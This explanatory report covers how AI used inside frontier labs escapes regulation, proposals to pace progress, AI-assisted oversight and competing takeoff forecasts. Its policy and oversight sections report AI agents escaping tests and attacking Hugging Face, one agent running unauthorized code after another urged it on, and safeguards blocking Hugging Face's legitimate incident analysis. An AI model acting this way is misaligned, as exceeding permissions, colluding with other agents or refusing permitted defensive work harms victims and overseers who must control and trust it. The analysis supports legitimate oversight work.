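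OpenAI had some of the necessary information in late May, but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Collecting more data wouldn't fix that by itself. Outsiders found out because the agents had attacked one of them. If the agents had only sped up OpenAI's research or tampered with the next model's training, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

A company's managers might notice a gradual speed-up in research more easily than a break-in, since they watch their own progress closely. But they would have less reason to treat the speed-up as a problem.

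### Why internal use is hard to see

When a company releases an AI system, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a system that only its developer uses produces none of these signals. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

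Internal systems can also be more dangerous than the public versions. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request, and may let these models read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a misaligned AI could corrupt the research it was helping with, and that a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

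Most safety rules also require an assessment when a system is released, but an internal system has no release date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with more training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was big enough to require a new assessment. The company may also have made several variants of it by then.

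Regulators normally establish that a law applies to a company before they demand documents, but with AI companies they may need the documents to establish that the law applies. Other industries have avoided this problem. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people. According to CSET, evidence about automated AI research still comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish.

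### What the rules cover

As of December 2026, the strongest rules on internal use come from two American states.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover AI used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Yes, but mostly through confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Yes, in much the same way |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with stronger enforcement powers since August | Probably, but with less detail than for released models |
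| US pre-release framework | Voluntary | No, unless the company plans a release |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Possibly, depending on standards due in January |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. They must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define that term. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and also requires developers to register with the state.

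California gives companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. At the faster pace, about five months' worth of progress would happen in 15 days, and two and a half years' worth in a quarter. Neither state has an independent way to check what companies report. California protects some employees who raise concerns, which may be the best chance of learning that a summary is false.

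The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal AI, and that the Act's exemption for scientific research shouldn't extend to developing commercial models, but their reading is untested. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply, sets out detailed commitments covering a model's whole life cycle, but regulators get a full report on a model only when the company puts it on the market. For internal systems, they mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

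Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from tests. An investigation could settle how far the law applies to a company's own research.

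The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June called for a framework that would give officials access to the best models up to 30 days before release, which doesn't help with a model that a company never releases. The government can still act quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. However, officials knew which models to withdraw because Anthropic had already released them.

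On September 29, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies must hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, so they may have to choose auditors before knowing what the auditors must check (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, though her own company sells such audits.

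The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. It would also require companies to report incidents, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this would apply only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so the bill might not have required a report.

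### Reports and resident auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they oversee their internal systems. Companies would also report how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labor, which economists need to know to estimate the returns to research effort. If every company reported the same measures, regulators could notice when one began to advance faster than the others.

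Governments could check the reports by placing auditors inside the companies permanently. These auditors could test a system before the company used it for research, without first spending weeks learning how the company operates. A legal right of access would also matter, since METR could work at Anthropic only because the company invited it. METR also had to leave much of its evidence out of its report, whereas an official auditor could pass such evidence to a regulator without publishing it, as bank examiners already do.

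Banking also shows how resident supervision can fail. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Depositors then withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Auditors at an AI company would likewise need the power to halt work, or direct access to someone who had it.

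In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan and promised that Anthropic would accept them whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees, check the company's safety practices and report incidents. They had begun work by November.

### Speed limits

Amodei's next two steps are for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement,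 but he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

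Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. If a regulator let a company's systems double in capability every four months, and the company could double it in five weeks, the company would have about 12 weeks left in each period for safety work. The limit would have no effect if progress stayed slow, so it would do little harm if an intelligence explosion turned out to be impossible.

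But the regulator would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily get around. Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on loss, a model's error in predicting text. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that loss doesn't reflect the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving V3 more of this later training, so a limit based only on loss wouldn't have distinguished between the two models.

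Who sets the limits also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favorite. The June order against Anthropic shows that officials can already single out one company's models, whatever their reasons. Limits set by the industry could also favor one company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit on everyone's pace could protect its lead, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

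Delay would also lead to deaths if it postponed medical advances. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The number of deaths would depend on what is limiting medical progress. If Narayanan is right that clinical trials will remain the bottleneck, slowing AI research by a year would delay new treatments by less than a year. Limiting AI to today's pace of improvement would also lead to far fewer deaths than a complete halt.

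### Verifying a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that stops alone lets a rival take the lead, so the condition is reasonable for any single company. But if every company adopts it, none will slow down until someone has built a way to check whether the others are slowing down too.

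Countries have verified limits on other technologies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites, but Anthropic notes that such systems took decades to build. It also thinks training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The chips used for training have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued while its rivals paused could end up far ahead.

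Large clusters are easy to find in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or doing research. Inspectors would need to learn that another way, perhaps from records kept by the hardware or from people on site. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop such tools now, before they have an agreement to enforce.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may be the best place to start. The American government can send inspectors to American companies without China's permission, and those companies have most of the leading models. The risk, which Anthropic also raises, is that less careful developers elsewhere would catch up. Chinese models are a few months behind, so a short domestic slowdown could use up most of the American lead.

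### Whether AI could speed up oversight too

Overseers would also have AI, and they would probably need it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took about 17,600 actions during the attack. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven weeks of full-time work to check them all.

Anthropic already uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code. Human reviewers had missed all the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website, and in a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of them. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, which gives it a reason to hand more of the checking to Claude.

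Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company would measure publicly: oversight of its agents, how much research AI does, and how the company uses its chips. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Such oversight is becoming more necessary as AI leads more of the company's research.

AI may also speed up the research that oversight depends on. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the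 problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research, but they say nobody has found a reliable way to use AI for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. At OpenAI, some agents adopted goals from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead. If people trusted an AI monitor that other agents could persuade, it would be worse than having no monitor.

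AI models may also refuse to help people who need them in an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Governments and auditors could avoid this by arranging access to suitable models beforehand.

AI can probably speed up detection and checking more than decisions. It could read a company's records overnight, but officials would still have to agree on what to do, and a court might have to approve their decision. Officials could at least practice making these decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's research institute to study how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The United States and China have also set up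 a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so each government would already know whom to call.

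## Forecasts of how fast takeoff would be

Davidson's 2023 model gives about a 25 percent chance that takeoff will last less than a year, if takeoff means going from AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The chance is about 10 percent if takeoff means going from AI that can do a fifth of AI research to AI that can do all of it. The first figure is higher because Davidson expects AI to take over research ahead of other work, so AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks would already be speeding up its own development. Other forecasters define the start and end of takeoff by other abilities, so their numbers can differ even when they agree about what will happen.

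### From a fifth of the work to all of it

The 2023 model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a company doubles the compute in its training runs and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to be growing more than fivefold a year by then, and thought it could grow a hundredfold a year. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher one.

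In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research cut the time needed by a factor of about 2.5. Overall, he gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would take less than three years and an 80 percent chance that it would take less than ten. Even if progress had no jumps, he gave about a 15 percent chance that it would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than five.

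The evidence on Davidson's guess of a 10,000-fold gap is limited and mixed. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a neural network three times as large needs only about ten times the compute to train. If chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of human work, the gap could be far smaller than he guessed. But machines may already do more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, and the methods that achieved this came nowhere near doing the rest, which suggests the gap could also be larger.

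The forecast also depends on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson's central guess was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 calculations. If it takes 10^31 instead, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under a year rises to 40 percent, partly because takeoff would begin while companies could still quickly increase their share of the world's chips.

### The year after full automation

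Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought starts much later, when a company has already replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It keeps the company's chips constant and estimates how much progress better software alone would bring.

Forecasts of takeoff speed depend mainly on three guesses. Davidson and Houlden guess that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put *r*, the returns to research effort, between 0.4 and 3.6, which makes it about 60 percent likely that progress would then accelerate further. They also guess that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching the limit of what the chips can do. About four of those factors would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest depend on how far software could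 surpass the brain, which is unknown.

With these inputs, the model gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years of progress would. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 tenfold increases, far more than the guessed limit allows, or a new kind of AI that doesn't need them.

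Most of this result comes from the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. They guess that the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. If software kept improving at that initial faster pace, the chance of three years' progress in one year would be 60 percent and the chance of ten years' progress would be 17 percent, almost the same as in the full model. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. The full model gives a 40 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, about twice the chance from the initial speed-up alone.

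The median of 8 is therefore the first part of the forecast to check. One of its sources was a survey of only five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of the overall speedup in progress ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the average was 14.

### *AI 2027* and its replacement

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

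| Step | Time for people alone | 80 percent interval | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best coder to the best AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none | 1.5 to 10 years | 5×, rising to 25× |
| From the best AI researcher to a vastly better one | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25×, rising to 250× |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250×, rising to 2,000× |

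The central guesses add up to 118 years of human research. If AI worked at the lower speed throughout each step, the sequence would take 23 months, and at the higher speed it would take about three and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, in which the speed rises during each step, gave a median of about a year. Its 80 percent interval ran from three months to more than 70 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure their 250-fold speed-up against a slower baseline than Davidson and Houlden, who don't expect even a 30-fold one without a new kind of AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI with what people alone would achieve from that point on, with no new chips and the easy ideas already gone. Davidson and Houlden compare it with 2020–2024, when companies were rapidly adding both staff and chips. By Forethought's rough calculation, its own model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion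 faster than the *AI 2027* median.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how long superintelligence will take after that. The new model puts full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up AI research less before then.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a one in five chance that it takes more than ten years. The median is twice the *AI 2027* figure, but part of the increase comes from measuring from an earlier milestone. An AI counts as an "automated coder" if a company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI, which is a lower standard than outdoing the best programmer at everything.

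Subtracting one median forecast date from another doesn't give the median length of takeoff. Lifland's median date for an automated coder was 2032, and his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task was 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. The later date depends on two uncertain waits, one until the automated coder and one from then until the more capable AI, and a long delay in either pushes it back.

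The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff than before. The old model assumed that a software improvement helps immediately, while the new one simulates the training run that a company needs first, so very fast takeoffs are less common. Lifland forecasts a faster takeoff than the model does because the model leaves out automated chip design and manufacturing. Brendan Halstead, another project member, sets a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

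The August update also introduced a new way to predict when takeoff would start. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that it will make them about 20 times as fast by the time it can replace them. The gain, meaning the speedup minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, as he estimates, this takes about 21 months, until spring 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the same method gives a date about a year later.

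The project's forecasts now describe what would happen if AI progressed as fast as the technology allows. A government slowdown could therefore make the forecast dates wrong without showing that the model itself was wrong.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

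Respondents were more cautious when asked what would happen after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but considers it a real possibility.

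The answers to these questions depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Because wording can shift the answers by 69 years, they aren't much help in judging whether takeoff would last one year or three.

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists and 8 percent among superforecasters. The gap mostly closed when they assumed that AI could beat people at month-long,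 open-ended research projects, with medians of 20.5 percent for specialists and 18 percent for superforecasters.

The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. This gap did not close when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast.

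*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth.

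In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, passes on several explanations for this split: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, company staff have watched their own models exceed expectations, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. Of these, only the staff's experience with their models gives outsiders a reason to trust the companies' researchers more than the academics. Field's sample can't show how much each explanation matters, since only 25 of the 182 researchers he invited agreed to take part.

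### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes Christiano's one in three chance of a fast takeoff, which refers to his test based on world output.

| Forecaster | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | AI can improve itself | Superintelligence | Anything from seconds to years, with no probabilities | Improvements compound |
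| Christiano | By 2022 | Ordinary economic growth | World output doubles in one year | One in three chance that no four-year doubling comes first | Many companies compete for each improvement |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 25% under one year, 50% under three | Ability rises smoothly with effective compute |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | AI does nearly all research | Up to five years later | Even chance that technology advances over ten times as fast | None (opinion survey) |
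| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | AI codes better than anyone | Superintelligence | Median of about one year | No extra training compute |
| Forethought | August 2025 | AI does all AI research | One year later | 60% for three years of progress, 20% for ten | Fixed chips and smooth trends |
| METR | August 2025 | Any time | Before 2029 | 20% or 8% for two years at triple speed | None (opinion survey) |
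| Lifland | 2026 | AI can replace programmers | Superintelligence | Median of two years, 20% over ten | Growth in chips and staff slows in the 2030s |

A hypothetical timeline shows how much of the variation comes from measuring takeoff between different milestones. Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in January 2027, can replace programmers in January 2028, and codes better than any human by mid-2028. It can do every cognitive task in July 2029 and becomes superintelligent in January 2030. Takeoff then lasts two and a half years by Davidson's definition, two years by Lifland's and 18 months by the one in *AI 2027*. Each figure is fairly close to that forecast's median, so forecasts that look quite different could all turn out roughly right.

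METR's 20 percent and Forethought's 60 percent are both probabilities of progress at three times the earlier pace, but Forethought's applies only if AI has already automated the research. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance of that automation happening in time could accept both figures, since a third of 60 percent is 20 percent.

Some of the disagreement is real. Yudkowsky thinks takeoff could last days, which would require the kind of breakthrough that Forethought's model excludes by assuming smooth trends. The model therefore can't be evidence against his view, and Davidson and Houlden say it underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

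### Why new evidence may not settle it

At a workshop in July 2025, CSET found that participants often talked past each other because they imagined the automation of AI research differently. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the research and multiply its output by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Others expected automation to advance just as far but bring too little progress to sustain itself. It is also possible that some tasks will resist automation and hold back everything else, or that progress will be fast but keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

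A fast takeoff and a slower one can look alike for years. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that as AI takes over more tasks, it will speed up the automation of the rest. Skeptics think companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits both views.

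CSET's January 2026 report suggests watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting a research strategy. But its authors knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, and they warn that clear signs of progress in either area may appear only shortly before full automation. Companies could also report whether their researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do.

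Workshop participants also disagreed about whether AI that could automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others thought it would first need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. This may help explain why METR's two groups nearly agreed about the pace of AI progress but disagreed so much about its effects.

### Guesses inside formal models

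A common criticism of these models is that their equations make guesses look like measurements. The blogger titotal made a detailed case against the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had found some real faults, which the project corrected, but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that relying on intuition is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

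This is a reasonable defense of writing the guesses down, but a weaker defense of the results. Once the guesses are explicit, other people can see which ones matter and what is missing, such as the training time that the AI Futures Model left out until August. Three ways of predicting full coding automation gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence, but he had guessed the inputs to all three. The project admits that its members may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

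Using the same model hasn't brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together. A reader of the August update pointed this out, and Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning". If the model added much evidence to their intuitions, their forecasts should have converged.

### Predictions that have come due

Nobody can test a forecast of takeoff speed until takeoff is under way, but some predictions about the years before it can already be checked. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress overall than has occurred, and the project has also checked several of the scenario's details. The scenario put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the American leader, while the actual gap was about four months by one measure. It also predicted that the leader would be secure against major criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, which the project doubts is true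 of Anthropic or OpenAI. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which hardly rose in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

Lifland's first model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He distrusted that result and chose 2030 by intuition, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that matches top experts from 2028 to 2030 after the scenario came out. In 2026, he moved it to an earlier date.

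AI researchers have also changed their minds abruptly. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers gave later dates in subsequent surveys, so they hadn't simply been too cautious. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters again raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

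At least one of the researchers' predictions seems to have come true early. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by itself. By August 2026, Field had described a system that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built, in which an agent edits training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again.

METR's survey question will be settled by the end of 2028. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, and progress during it would have to average three times the pace of 2018–2024. If the field as a whole matched Anthropic's doubled pace in 2027, and the pace before that doubling was typical of 2018–2024, progress would have to double again in 2028, to four times the old pace, to reach that average.
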